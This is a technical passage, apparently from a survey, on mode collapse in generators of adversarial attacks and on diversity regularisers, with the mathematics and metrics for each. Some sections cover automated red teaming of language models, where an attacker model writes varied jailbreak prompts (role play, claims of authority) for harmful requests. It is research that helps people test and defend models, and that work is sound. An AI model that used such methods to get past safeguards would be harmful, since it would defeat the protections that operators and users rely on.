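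The first term treats the discriminator as fixed. Metz and colleagues call each step along it "a partial collapse towards a delta function", which is a distribution with all its probability on one point. The second term accounts for how the discriminator responds to the generator, and it raises the loss of a generator that concentrates its output. A frozen target's weights do not depend on the generator, so $d\theta_D^K/d\theta_G$ is zero for every $K$ and only the first term remains.

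### What counts as a mode

The attacker also lacks a data set to copy. An ordinary GAN can learn from real photographs which kinds of image exist and how common each one is. Mopuri and colleagues wanted their generator to cover $\Delta$, the set of all universal perturbations below a given size that fool their classifier, but they had no samples from it.

This makes "mode" harder to define. A perturbation either belongs to $\Delta$ or does not, so $\Delta$ has no density with peaks. A generator could spread its outputs evenly over the set or favour the most successful members, and no data would show which was right. Researchers therefore have to choose what counts as a kind of attack, such as a separate region of input space, a wrong label that the target tends to give, or, in text, a style of argument.

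Mopuri and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial perturbations lie in large contiguous regions, not scattered pockets. If so, a generator could reach every region and still produce very few distinct attacks. Many-to-one collapse is still a meaningful concept in this setting, but mode dropping means little until someone lists the kinds of perturbation. Mopuri and colleagues also write that repeated runs of earlier methods end at very similar universal perturbations, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found theirs to be nearly perpendicular. These statements can both be true only if the two groups measured similarity differently.

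### Why one attack is enough

Suppose that attack $a$ fools the frozen target with probability $s(a)$, and that the generator produces it with probability $p(a)$. The generator's expected success is

$$S(p)=\sum_a p(a)\,s(a)\;\le\;\max_a s(a)$$

A generator's success rate against a fixed classifier is the average of its attacks' success rates, weighted by how often it produces each one. Repeating an attack does not lower its success rate. The average cannot exceed the success rate of the best attack, and a generator that always produces that attack reaches this limit.

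Take two attacks that succeed 90% and 80% of the time, and let $p$ be the share of outputs that use the better one. Then

$$S(p)=0.9p+0.8(1-p)=0.8+0.1p$$

The success rate is highest at $p=1$. An even split succeeds 85% of the time, which is five percentage points lower. But the formula leaves out a benefit of variety, since a defender who blocks the better attack stops all of the collapsed generator's output but only half of the evenly split generator's.

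In an ordinary GAN, an output's score falls when the generator overuses it, as happened to the first cluster in Unterthiner and colleagues' example. With a fixed classifier, $s(a)$ stays the same however often the generator produces $a$.

The same reasoning applies to any loss that averages the scores of individual outputs, including $L_f$. The attack that training favours need not be the one that succeeds most often. Suppose the classifier gives the original label probability 0.01 when the 90% attack works and 0.99 when it fails, while for the 80% attack these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6. The average losses are 0.47 for the 90% attack and 0.36 for the 80% attack, so training on $L_f$ favours the 80% attack.

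Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, make the same point from the defender's side. Standard adversarial training looks for the single worst perturbation of each image. They replaced it with the worst distribution of perturbations, and observed that

$$\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}\big[\mathcal L(f(x+\delta),y)\big]\;\le\;\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal L(f(x+\delta),y)$$

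where $\mathcal L$ is the classifier's loss on the correct label $y$. The worst distribution therefore shrinks to a single point, and the method turns back into standard adversarial training. To prevent this they added an entropy term, which rewards spread. For a finite set of actions, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that such a term leaves every action with some probability at the optimum.

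### From the optimum to the training run

An optimum at $p=1$ does not guarantee that training gets there. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the path for a program that chooses among a list of outcomes and adjusts their probabilities by gradient ascent on expected reward. For outcomes $i$ and $j$ they derived

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

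where the advantage $a_i$ is the reward of outcome $i$ minus the current average reward. In the two-attack example the advantages are $0.1(1-p)$ and $-0.1p$, so the right-hand side is $0.2\,p(1-p)$. It is positive whenever both attacks are in use, so the better one always gains ground.

Sinha and colleagues describe the odds as growing exponentially. In this example the growth is slower, because the better attack's advantage shrinks as the generator produces it more often. A generator that stops training early may still produce the second attack occasionally.

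Their model also adjusts each probability directly, whereas a generator's outputs all share weights and move in small steps as those weights are adjusted. The outputs for different latent vectors may start near different successful attacks, and each may move to the nearest one and stop. Some variety can survive, but it depends on the starting weights, and the fooling loss does not preserve it.

### Ties, inputs and retrained targets

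If both attacks succeed 90% of the time, $S(p)$ is 0.9 for every $p$, and the loss permits collapse without favouring it. With only these two attacks available, both advantages are zero and the generator's probabilities don't change. Adding an output that always fails can upset this balance. Suppose the generator uses the two attacks 30% and 20% of the time and the failing output 50% of the time. The average reward is 0.45, so each attack has an advantage of 0.45, but the formula multiplies that advantage by the attack's current probability. The log-odds of the more common attack relative to the other therefore rise at a rate of $0.45\times(0.3-0.2)=0.045$, and its lead widens until the failures have nearly gone.

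Variety can also help when the generator sees the input. Suppose the 80% attack works on every image that resists the 90% one. A generator can then succeed on every image by picking the right attack for each, which means using the weaker attack on at least a tenth of them. The attack varies only with the image. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) proves that against a fixed classifier there is always a best attack that moves each input to one particular place, so an attacker gains nothing by randomising.

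The argument breaks down when the target can respond. Meunier and colleagues illustrate this with points on a line. Half are blue and lie at 0, and the rest are red, split evenly between −1 and 1. The attacker may move any point by up to 1. One classifier labels everything to the right of ½ red and the rest blue, and its mirror image labels everything to the left of −½ red and the rest blue. If the defender picks between them by tossing a coin, an attacker who moves every red point to 0 and every blue point to 1 causes errors on three quarters of the points on average. But a defender who knows this can always use the mirror-image classifier, which cuts the errors to half of the points. If the attacker instead moves each blue point to −1 or 1 with equal probability, the errors stay at three quarters on average whichever classifier the defender uses.

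Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, put a generator with a latent vector into a game of this kind:

$$\max_{g}\ \min_{f}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,z}\big[\ell(f(g(x,y,z)),y)\big]$$

For any one classifier $f$, the payoff is linear in the generator's output distribution, as before. The minimum over many classifiers is a concave function of that distribution, so a mixture of attacks can do better than any single attack in it. Bose and colleagues note that a generator without randomness cannot in general reach the equilibrium. One exception is when all the classifiers are linear. The best generator then shifts every input of a class by the same vector and needs no latent vector.

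Retraining the target does not always preserve variety. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacking language model against a defender that was updated every round, and the attacker still lost 37% to 39% of its variety. The defender stayed fixed during the attacker's two updates in each round, so the linear argument applied between defender updates. The experiment had no frozen defender for comparison, so the loss might have been larger without retraining. *Active Attacks* (2025) retrains the target and also resets the attacker's weights to stop it from returning to the same prompts.

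The substitute model in the black-box version of AdvGAN also changes during training, but it puts no such pressure on the generator. Xiao and colleagues retrain it on the real target's outputs, so it learns to be fooled by whatever fools the target, however often the generator repeats the attack. An ordinary discriminator instead learns to reject samples that the generator repeats too often. As the substitute comes to match the target more closely, the generator's task becomes the same as fooling a fixed classifier.

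### Ignoring the latent vector, ignoring the input

In its general form, an attack generator computes a perturbation $\delta=G(x,z)$ from an image $x$ and a latent noise vector $z$. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) sorts existing designs into those that take only noise and those that take only the image. Bose and colleagues use both inputs, as does one version of Dong and colleagues' method. Mode collapse can make the perturbation stop depending on either input.

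A generator that ignores $z$ gives each image a single perturbation. By the linear argument, this does not weaken the attack, since one best attack per image is enough. It can also be hard to notice, because the outputs still differ from image to image. *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) describes a similar problem in ordinary GANs, where a batch can look varied even though many latent vectors lead to indistinguishable outputs.

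A generator that ignores $x$ gives every image the same perturbation for a given $z$. This usually lowers the fooling rate, because some images need a different perturbation, but the loss can be small. A single universal perturbation fooled VGG-F on 93.7% of test images, so tailoring the perturbation to each image could add at most 6.3 percentage points, and tailoring is harder to learn. Dong and colleagues suspect that their generators lacked the capacity to find suitable perturbations for every input.

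Baluja and Fischer saw this kind of collapse in some of their Adversarial Transformation Networks. They trained two types against a frozen image classifier, Inception ResNet v2, and neither type used a latent vector. One type computed a perturbation and added it to the image. These perturbations gathered along the edges or in the corners, and were approximately the same and in the same place for every input. One such network, trained to make the classifier output "soccer ball", drew part of a ball in the lower left corner of each picture. Baluja and Fischer suggest that a change at the edge disturbs the classifier's other high-ranking labels less, and their loss rewarded keeping those labels in order.

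The second type, adversarial autoencoders, had to redraw the whole image while changing its classification. Their changes covered wider areas and followed the image's content. In a photograph of a dog, for example, they changed the area around the edges of the face but barely altered the sky. They also fooled the classifier more reliably. Their output had to depend on the image to reproduce it, which probably explains much of the difference.

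The pictures that Baluja and Fischer offer as evidence of "exceptional diversity" come from several different networks with four different target labels. These pictures show that the method can produce many kinds of attack, but not that any one trained generator does.

### What a realism discriminator adds

AdvGAN continues to train a discriminator, but Xiao and colleagues use it only to tell altered images from originals, which does not rule out collapse. The altered images vary because the original photographs do, even if the perturbation is always the same. A generator that adds nothing, with $G(x)=0$ for every image, is completely collapsed, yet it minimises the realism loss $\mathcal L_{\text{GAN}}$ exactly. The fooling loss pushes the generator away from zero, and the discriminator then limits how visible the perturbation can be.

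The discriminator still gives the generator some reason to vary its perturbations. Suppose images differ only in brightness, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the generator always adds 0.1. The total variation distance between altered and original images is then about 0.04. If the generator instead adds 0.1 to half of the images and subtracts it from the others, the distance falls to about 0.002. The discriminator therefore favours the varied generator, but only slightly, because the uniform change was already hard to detect. With real images, a strong discriminator can combine evidence from many pixels and would easily learn to detect a visible soccer ball in the corner of every image, so it discourages conspicuous repetition much more than subtle repetition.

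It also cannot make AdvGAN produce a second perturbation for the same image, because AdvGAN has no latent vector to vary. *GAN-based Generator of Adversarial Attack* (2025) reverses this for radio signals by giving the generator only noise. Its discriminator compares the signal plus perturbation with the clean signal, so varied signals can hide a repeated perturbation in the same way.

### Why the burden moves to the generator's loss

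Most remedies for mode collapse in ordinary GANs do not apply to a fixed classifier. Unrolling simulates updates that the target never makes. Packing and minibatch discrimination need a network trained to compare samples, but the target classifies one input at a time. Gradient penalties shape a discriminator during training, but the target is already trained and is not at risk of catastrophic forgetting. Wasserstein critics and R3GAN's paired loss need real examples of what the generator should produce, and nobody has a representative sample of successful attacks. An attacker can still apply these methods to AdvGAN's realism discriminator, but there they help the altered images match ordinary photographs.

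The generator and its loss remain. The fixed classifier scores each perturbation separately, so any reward for variety has to come from a term that compares outputs with one another. Mopuri and colleagues add such a term because they expect a generator trained on the fooling loss alone to settle on a limited set of effective perturbations. Because there is no data to imitate, whoever designs the term must also decide what makes two attacks different. In the two-attack example, the generator keeps using the weaker attack only if the term outweighs the gain of 0.1 per unit of $p$ from dropping that attack.

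## How can one tell that a generator has collapsed?

Complete collapse is visible in a page of sample outputs, but partial collapse can go unnoticed because nobody will compare thousands of outputs by eye. Researchers therefore use numerical measures. Most come from work on ordinary GANs, and many of those compare the generator's outputs with real data, which an attack generator lacks. Measures for an attack generator have to rely on its outputs and the target's response.

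### Counting modes

In toy experiments, researchers place the modes themselves, so they can count how many the generator reaches. In *VEEGAN*, Srivastava, Russell and colleagues (2017) used eight Gaussian clusters in a ring and 25 in a grid. They drew 2,500 points from each trained generator and called a point high-quality if it lay within three standard deviations of the nearest cluster centre. They counted a cluster as captured if it had at least one high-quality point.

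They reported the number of modes together with the share of high-quality points, because either figure alone can mislead. On the ring, an ordinary GAN put 99.3% of its points within range of a centre, but always the same one. The true data would score lower, at 98.9% according to *PacGAN*. On the grid, an unrolled GAN captured 23.6 of the 25 modes on average, but only 16% of its points were high-quality because it scattered them so widely.

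The count also depends on how many points one draws, as *Ensembles of GANs for synthetic training data generation* (2021) notes. Suppose one of the 25 clusters receives one point in 10,000 instead of its fair share of 400. It has a 22% chance of appearing among 2,500 points and is almost certain to appear among 125,000. *Rethinking Generative Mode Coverage* (2019) applies a stricter rule, counting a mode only if it receives at least 1% of its fair share. With 25 modes, the threshold is still one point for a sample of 2,500, but it rises to 50 for a sample of 125,000.

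For images, a trained classifier can count the classes a generator produces, as in the test with 1,000 combinations of three digits, but it misses many-to-one collapse because it identifies only classes. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Diagnosis and Calibration on GAN Intra-Mode Collapse*, add that some data, such as faces, have no list of classes to count. They instead pick one generated face, generate many more, and use a face-recognition network to measure their average similarity to the first, counting any face beyond a set distance as zero. A high average means that the generator often produces that person's face. The test needs neither the training data nor the generator's weights, so a defender could adapt it to a collection of captured attacks.

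### The birthday test

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, estimate how many distinct outputs a generator has by checking batches of its images for duplicates. They use the fact that in a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is slightly more than half, although there are 365 days to choose from. They draw a batch of $s$ images, a program picks out the 20 most similar pairs, and a person checks whether any pair shows the same image. They repeat this with new batches and look for the $s$ at which about half of the batches contain a duplicate.

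If the generator has $N$ equally likely outputs, the probability that a batch contains no duplicate is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{s-1}\Big(1-\frac{i}{N}\Big)\approx e^{-s(s-1)/2N}$$

Setting this to ½ gives $N\approx s(s-1)/(2\ln 2)$. If half of all batches of 24 contain a duplicate, then $N\approx 552/1.386\approx 398$, so the generator has about 400 outputs. Arora and Zhang use the rougher rule $N\approx s^2$, which gives 576.

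For a standard convolutional GAN trained on about 200,000 celebrity photographs, batches of about 400 generated faces were enough to find duplicates. Squaring the batch size gives a rough upper limit of 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the training set contained. The duplicates did not match any training photograph, so the generator had not simply memorised the data. In a further experiment, the estimated number of distinct faces grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off, in line with the theorem of Arora and colleagues.

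The formula assumes that all outputs are equally likely. A generator that produces one image 10% of the time and never repeats any other would show a duplicate in 61% of batches of 20, so the formula would give an estimate of about 200 outputs, far below the true number. Arora and Zhang accept this error because such unevenness is itself a failure. Deciding what counts as a duplicate is a bigger difficulty. The test worked poorly on blurry images, and it relies on human judgement, which is good for faces but of little use for perturbations that look like coloured noise. *GAIT* (2019) replaces the person with a distance threshold, but the estimate then depends on that threshold, which its experiments set on real handwritten digits so that the estimate came to about ten.

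### Precision, recall and coverage

The next group of measures treats each output as a point in space, usually defined by the internal features a trained network computes for the image. A ball around each generated point extends to its $k$-th nearest generated neighbour. Recall, which is meant to measure variety, is the share of real points that fall inside at least one of these balls. Precision, which measures realism, is the share of generated points that fall inside at least one ball drawn the same way around real points.

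Recall can be high even when variety within modes is gone, because isolated points have large balls. Suppose the real data are 1,000 values spaced evenly between 0 and 1, and a generator produces 100 values, 90 of them at 0.5 and the other ten at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. With $k=5$, the balls around those ten values cover the whole interval, so recall is 100% even though 90% of the outputs are identical.

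Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed coverage, which draws the balls around the real points instead:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\text{some generated point lies in } B(x_i, r_k(x_i))\big]$$

Here $x_i$ is a real point and $r_k(x_i)$ is the distance to its $k$-th nearest real neighbour. In the example these balls have a radius of 0.003, so each distinct generated value covers seven real ones and coverage is about 8%. If the generator spread its 100 values evenly, coverage would be 70%.

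Naeem and colleagues tested recall and coverage by gradually moving generated points from nine of ten clusters into the tenth. Recall did not fall until about 90% of the points were in one cluster, whereas coverage fell steadily. The two measures also differ in trained GANs. *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* reports a recall of 0.948 and a coverage of 0.372 for a GAN with the R1 penalty on data spread evenly around a ring.

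Coverage is also flawed because it expects only one generated point per ball, so a few samples can satisfy a dense region that should receive many. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, count the generated points in each ball up to a maximum of $k$, then rescale the result so that a score of 0.7 corresponds to a set in which 70% of samples are good. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six diversity measures, including recall and coverage, with simple checks. All six failed when one wide cloud of generated points replaced two separate real clusters, and all six changed with the size of the data set. They conclude that no current measure can establish that a generator is good, rather than just better than another.

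### Average distance between outputs

Mean pairwise distance, the average distance between every pair of outputs in a batch, needs no real data, so it also works for attack generators. However, *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) gives an example with 16 points in a square of side 1, where four copies at each corner have a mean distance of 0.91 and an even four-by-four grid has only 0.71. A generator can therefore score well by producing a few distant clumps of duplicates, which matters even more when the average serves as a training loss. The smallest distance has the opposite problem, since one duplicate pair brings it to zero however varied the rest are. According to Mironov and Prokhorenkova, a good measure should rise when any distance grows, fall when a duplicate replaces a distinct item, and change smoothly. None of the existing measures they examined has all three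 properties.

The result also depends on how distance is measured. A picture shifted by one pixel can be far from the original in pixel distance but look the same to a viewer. Two frames of television static are also far apart in pixel distance, but Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) point out in *Random Network Distillation as a Diversity Metric* that people see them as the same thing. Features from a trained network handle both cases better, but only on data like its training data. Naeem and colleagues converted generated recordings of spoken digits into images and scored them with a network trained on photographs, which gave a coverage of 0.020. An untrained, randomly initialised network gave 0.653, which matched the variety of digits they heard. A network trained on photographs may misjudge perturbations in the same way, because they aren't photographs either.

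### Measures made for attack generators

Mopuri and colleagues measure the variety of a generator's perturbations by the wrong labels they cause. They add the perturbations to 50,000 test images, record the classifier's predictions, and find the smallest number of labels that account for 95% of them. A low number means that most images get the same few labels.

A high label count is harder to interpret. A single perturbation can push different images to different labels, and the older method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reached 173 labels on VGG-F without a diversity term. The count also includes images that the perturbation failed to fool, which usually keep their original labels. Because those labels are spread over 1,000 classes, a perturbation that fooled no images could score around 950. Counting only the fooled images would remove this error.

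For language models, Tava compares the attacker with its own untrained version. The attacker writes eight prompts for each harmful request in a fixed list. A text-embedding network, which turns a text into a vector, then gives the average cosine distance between the valid prompts for request $b$ after $u$ updates, written $d_b(u)$. Attack Diversity Retention is

$$\mathrm{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

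An ADR of 1 means the attacker has kept its initial spread, and 0.75 means it has lost a quarter. If the distances for two requests start at 0.2 and 0.3 and end at 0.2 and 0.1, ADR is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, although the spread for the first request did not change. Because the formula compares prompts only within a request, an attacker that reused the same eight templates for every request could still score 1. A high score may also mean only that the untrained attacker's prompts varied little.

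The embedding distance between two prompts depends partly on their length. Before any training, the shortest third of Tava's prompt pairs had average distances of 0.239 to 0.261, compared with 0.196 to 0.208 for the longest third. An attacker that only learns to write longer prompts will therefore seem to lose variety. Tava added a second version of ADR that compares pairs of similar length, and its final values were 0.07 to 0.09 higher than the original's.

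Counting the strategies a generator uses is closer to what a defender wants to know. Tava wrote short descriptions of seven strategies, such as role play or a claim of authority, and a program assigned each successful prompt to the nearest one, or to "Other" if none was close. The entropy of the category shares, divided by $\ln 8$, is 1 when all eight categories are equally common and 0 when only one appears. However, a prompt that combines two strategies gets only one label, and a new strategy may be labelled as an existing one. The labels come from the same embedding network as ADR, so they are not evidence independent of it, and no person checked them.

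### Attacks that look different but share a weakness

A defender needs to know whether one repair would stop both of two attacks, but distance measures only how different they look. Tava counts prompts as near-duplicates above a cosine similarity of 0.95, but acknowledges that paraphrases of one template can fall below this cutoff. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found universal image perturbations that were nearly perpendicular to one another, yet mostly led to the same few wrong labels.

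Attacks that produce the same labels do not necessarily exploit the same weakness, since VGG-F remained vulnerable to new perturbations after training on ten others. The only way to tell whether attacks share a weakness is to repair the target against some of them and test whether the rest still work.

### Success and validity

A diversity score means little without the fooling rate, or success rate, of the same outputs, because random noise is very diverse but fools a classifier far less often than universal perturbations do. If two perturbations each move every pixel of a 224 × 224 colour image up or down by 10 at random, their normalised inner product is typically around 0.003, compared with up to 0.1 for the universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

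Generated inputs must also be valid. A perturbation has to stay within its size limit, an altered program still has to run, and a prompt has to ask for what the attacker wants. Tava's filter accepts prompts of 20 to 1,499 characters that do not open with a stock refusal. A string of random words would pass this filter, so the success rate is needed to detect such cases.

The safest approach is to measure variety only among valid, successful attacks. Counts of labels or strategies tend to grow with the number of attacks examined, so a fair comparison also uses the same number of attacks from each generator.

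### What a sound report contains

Training the same generator from several random seeds shows how much the result depends on chance. In two of Tava's three runs, the spread of the prompts rose above its starting value before falling below it, so a single early measurement would have supported the wrong conclusion. Srivastava and colleagues average their scores over five runs.

Each score also needs a confidence interval. Tava computes one by drawing requests at random from the list, with repeats allowed, and recalculating ADR 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. It covers uncertainty about the choice of requests but not about the training seed, so it cannot replace repeated training runs.

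Researchers need a run with the diversity weight at zero and everything else unchanged before they can credit a diversity regulariser with an improvement, because a generator trained only to fool the target model may still produce some variety. Mopuri and colleagues compare weights of 0.1, 1 and 10 but do not report a run at zero. They also compare their generator with an older method, but the two differ in much more than the diversity term.

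The most informative test is to split the generator's successful attacks into two sets, train a copy of the target to resist the first, and measure how many attacks in the second still work. If the generator has collapsed, few should, even if the attacks looked different from one another. The result depends on the copy. A weak one may memorise the first set without learning anything general, and one that rejects everything would make any generator look collapsed, so the copy's accuracy on ordinary inputs should also be reported. Training a new generator against the copy instead tests whether weaknesses remain that the first generator never found.

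## How does a diversity regulariser work?

A diversity regulariser is an extra term in the generator's loss that falls as the outputs become more different from one another. The full loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{fool}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{div}}$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{fool}}$ is the fooling loss, $\mathcal L_{\text{div}}$ is the diversity loss, and the diversity weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second counts against the first. The fooling loss averages the target's scores for single outputs. The diversity loss depends on several outputs at once, or on the link between an output and its latent vector, so repeating a successful attack now has a cost. In each step the training program draws a batch of latent vectors, computes both terms, and adjusts the generator's weights using the sum of their gradients. Training settles where the two gradients cancel.

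### The price of variety in the two-attack example

In the two-attack example, the generator uses an attack that succeeds 90% of the time with probability $p$ and otherwise one that succeeds 80% of the time. With the fooling loss alone, $p=1$ is best. A simple measure of variety is the chance that two independent draws give different attacks, which is $2p(1-p)$. Adding $\lambda$ times this chance to the success rate gives the quantity to maximise:

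$$J(p)=0.8+0.1p+2\lambda p(1-p)$$

Its slope is $0.1+2\lambda(1-2p)$, which is zero at

$$p=0.5+\frac{0.025}{\lambda}$$

For any $\lambda$ below 0.05, this formula gives a value above 1, so the best available choice is still $p=1$ and the term has no effect. Above 0.05, the generator starts using the weaker attack again.

Entropy, $-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$, also measures variety. If the regulariser uses $\lambda$ times the entropy instead of the chance of a difference, the best $p$ satisfies $p/(1-p)=e^{0.1/\lambda}$.

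| $\lambda$ | $p$ with the difference term | Success | $p$ with the entropy term | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 90% | 0.993 | 89.9% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 90% | 0.881 | 88.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 87.5% | 0.731 | 87.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 85.5% | 0.550 | 85.5% |

The entropy term has no threshold. Near $p=1$, shifting outputs to the second attack raises the entropy at the rate $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1, so the generator always produces some of the second attack, though at $\lambda=0.02$ it makes up only 0.7% of outputs.

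Variety lowers the average success rate by at most five percentage points here, because both attacks work. Suppose the generator could also produce a million different outputs that always fail. With the entropy term at $\lambda=0.1$, each output's share is proportional to $e^{s/0.1}$, where $s$ is its success rate. That is about 8,100 for the better attack, 2,980 for the other and 1 for each failure, so 99% of outputs would fail. At $\lambda=0.05$ only 1.3% would. The difference term at $\lambda=0.1$ excludes the failures, because its optimum uses only outputs with a success rate above 75%. Such a threshold is also why the difference term adds no variety when its weight is small.

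A neural generator's outputs vary continuously, so two of them are almost never identical. The probability that they differ stays close to 1 even when the generator has almost completely collapsed. Published regularisers therefore use quantities that change smoothly with the outputs.

### Pushing the outputs of a batch apart

Minibatch discrimination leaves the comparison between samples to the discriminator. The pull-away term is a compact way to move it into the generator's own loss. A network computes a feature vector $s_i$ for each of the $B$ outputs in a batch, and the term averages the squared cosine similarity over all pairs:

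$$\mathcal L_{\text{PT}}=\frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\left(\frac{s_i\cdot s_j}{\|s_i\|\,\|s_j\|}\right)^2$$

For two outputs whose feature vectors are at an angle $\theta$, the term equals $\cos^2\theta$, and its slope is $-\sin 2\theta$. The slope is steepest at 45 degrees and zero at 90. It also approaches zero as the two outputs become identical, so the term does little for a batch that has already collapsed and has to be applied from the start of training. Because of the square, the term gives a vector and its opposite the same penalty, although adding a perturbation to an image and subtracting it can affect a classifier quite differently.

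Determinantal methods arrange the same cosine similarities in a $B\times B$ matrix $K$. The determinant of $K$ is the squared volume of the box whose edges are the feature vectors, scaled to length 1. A single duplicate flattens the box and makes the determinant zero, however varied the other outputs are. If two of three outputs are identical and the third is perpendicular to them, the pull-away term is ⅓, while $-\log\det K$ is infinite. For two outputs whose feature vectors are at angle $\theta$, $-\log\det K$ has slope $-2\cot\theta$, so the gradient pushing them apart grows as the angle shrinks.

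Computing the determinant takes time proportional to the cube of the batch size, and the determinant is always zero when the batch has more outputs than the feature vectors have dimensions. The method GDPP compares the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the matrix for a generated batch with those for a batch of real data, rather than maximising the determinant. The generator therefore learns how much the data vary and in which directions. This suits ordinary GANs, but an attacker has no batch of real examples to compare with.

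*Diversity Regularized Adversarial Learning* (Ayinde, Nishihama and Zurada, 2019) applies similar mathematics to the networks themselves. It penalises squared similarities between a network's filters, the sets of weights each layer uses to detect patterns in its input. The penalty ignores pairs with a similarity below 0.5, since some sharing of features is useful. Trained on handwritten digits, an ordinary convolutional GAN began to collapse around its 45th pass through the data, at about the time its generator's filters became more alike. The regularised version did not collapse. However, the penalty does not measure the generator's outputs, and a generator with perfectly distinct filters can still ignore $z$, so the penalty offers weaker protection than the result on digits might suggest.

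### Dividing output distance by latent distance

Attack generators that receive both an image and a latent vector share a difficulty with conditional GANs, which generate an image from some other input such as a sketch or a label. The input is large and structured and the latent vector is small, so the generator learns to use the first and neglect the second. Mao, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Mode Seeking Generative Adversarial Networks for Diverse Image Synthesis*, reward a generator for responding to $z$. They draw two latent vectors for the same input $c$ and maximise

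$$r=\frac{d(G(c,z_1),\,G(c,z_2))}{d(z_1,z_2)}$$

where $d$ is a distance, in their case the sum of absolute differences. A generator that ignores $z$ has a ratio of zero. The term needs no additional network, only a second output for each input.

Mao and colleagues used $\lambda=1$ throughout. In one test they added the term to Pix2Pix, which turned diagrams of building fronts into photographs but produced almost the same photograph for every $z$. Its LPIPS score, the average distance between generated images in a trained network's feature space, rose from 0.0003 to 0.1894. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) fell from 139 to 93, so the images also became more like the real ones. On ten classes of small photographs, where the baseline generator had collapsed less, FID fell only from 29.65 to 28.73.

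Yang, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-Sensitive Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, proposed nearly the same term at about the same time, with an upper limit $\tau$:

$$\mathcal L_z(G)=\mathbb E\big[\min(r,\,\tau)\big]$$

Here $r$ is the same ratio, and the average is over random pairs of latent vectors. The generator maximises this quantity, so the loss includes it with a minus sign.

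Yang and colleagues relate the ratio to the generator's gradient. Move in a straight line $\gamma(t)$ from $z_1$ to $z_2$ and follow the output as it changes. The direct distance between the first and last outputs cannot exceed the length of the path between them, so

$$\frac{\|G(x,z_2)-G(x,z_1)\|}{\|z_2-z_1\|}\;\le\;\int_0^1\|\nabla_z G(x,\gamma(t))\|\,dt$$

A higher ratio on the left forces up the average gradient on the right, so the generator's output must change with the latent vector at some point on the line.

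Their second argument concerns how collapse spreads. Suppose one training step moves the output for $z_1$ closer to some image by a distance $\epsilon$. If the ratio around $z_1$ is at most $\rho$ before and after the step, then the output for every latent vector within $\epsilon/(4\rho)$ of $z_1$ also moves closer, by at least $\epsilon/2$. With $\epsilon=0.4$, this radius is 0.1 when $\rho=1$ and 1 when $\rho=0.1$, so a flat generator moves many outputs together. The argument does not prove that outputs for latent vectors outside this radius stay where they are.

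### Why the ratio needs a ceiling

Yang and colleagues describe $\tau$ as a safeguard for numerical stability. Without it, the distance between outputs can grow indefinitely, while the fooling loss cannot fall below its minimum. Multiplying every output by ten multiplies the ratio by ten, so at some scale the generator gains more from larger outputs than it could lose by failing to fool the target. The ceiling $\tau$ limits the reward to $\lambda\tau$.

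Limiting the size of the outputs prevents this, and Yang and colleagues drop $\tau$ for generators whose final layer keeps outputs within a fixed range. But the ratio can also become large because its denominator is very small. Let $z$ be a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and compare two generators whose outputs stay between 0 and 1. The first returns $z$ itself, so it produces every value equally often, and its ratio is always 1. The second returns 0 when $z$ is below ½ and 1 otherwise. Its ratio is 0 for two latent numbers in the same half and $1/|z_1-z_2|$ for numbers in different halves. The average is $2\ln 2\approx1.39$, so the generator with only two outputs gets the better score. With $\tau=1$, the first generator still scores 1 and the second drops to 0.5.

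The effect is smaller in practice because two random latent vectors with many dimensions are rarely close together. Yang and colleagues tested latent vectors of different lengths, all with at least eight dimensions.

Another solution is to minimise the inverse of the ratio, $1/r$. Its slope is $-1/r^2$, which is 100 in size at $r=0.1$ and 0.01 at $r=10$. The push is strong for a nearly collapsed generator and almost vanishes for a varied one, with no ceiling to choose. *Deep Generative Models for Proton Zero Degree Calorimeter Simulations in ALICE, CERN* (2024) gives this form for a GAN that simulates the response of a particle detector, and multiplies it by a weight for each input:

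$$\mathcal L_{\text{div}}=w(c)\left(\frac{d(G(c,z_1),\,G(c,z_2))}{d(z_1,z_2)}\right)^{-1}$$

The weight $w(c)$, from *Selectively increasing the diversity of GAN-generated samples* (2022), measures how much the real images for condition $c$ differ from one another. It keeps the generator from producing varied images for particles that always leave the same trace. An attack generator could use a similar weight, since some images may have many successful perturbations and others only one, but the attacker would first need to estimate how many each image has.

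Even a bounded term can do harm if $\lambda$ is too large. Yang and colleagues varied the weight for a generator that draws building fronts from label maps:

| $\lambda$ | FID (lower is better) | LPIPS (higher is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.07 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 57.20 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 191 | 0.20 |

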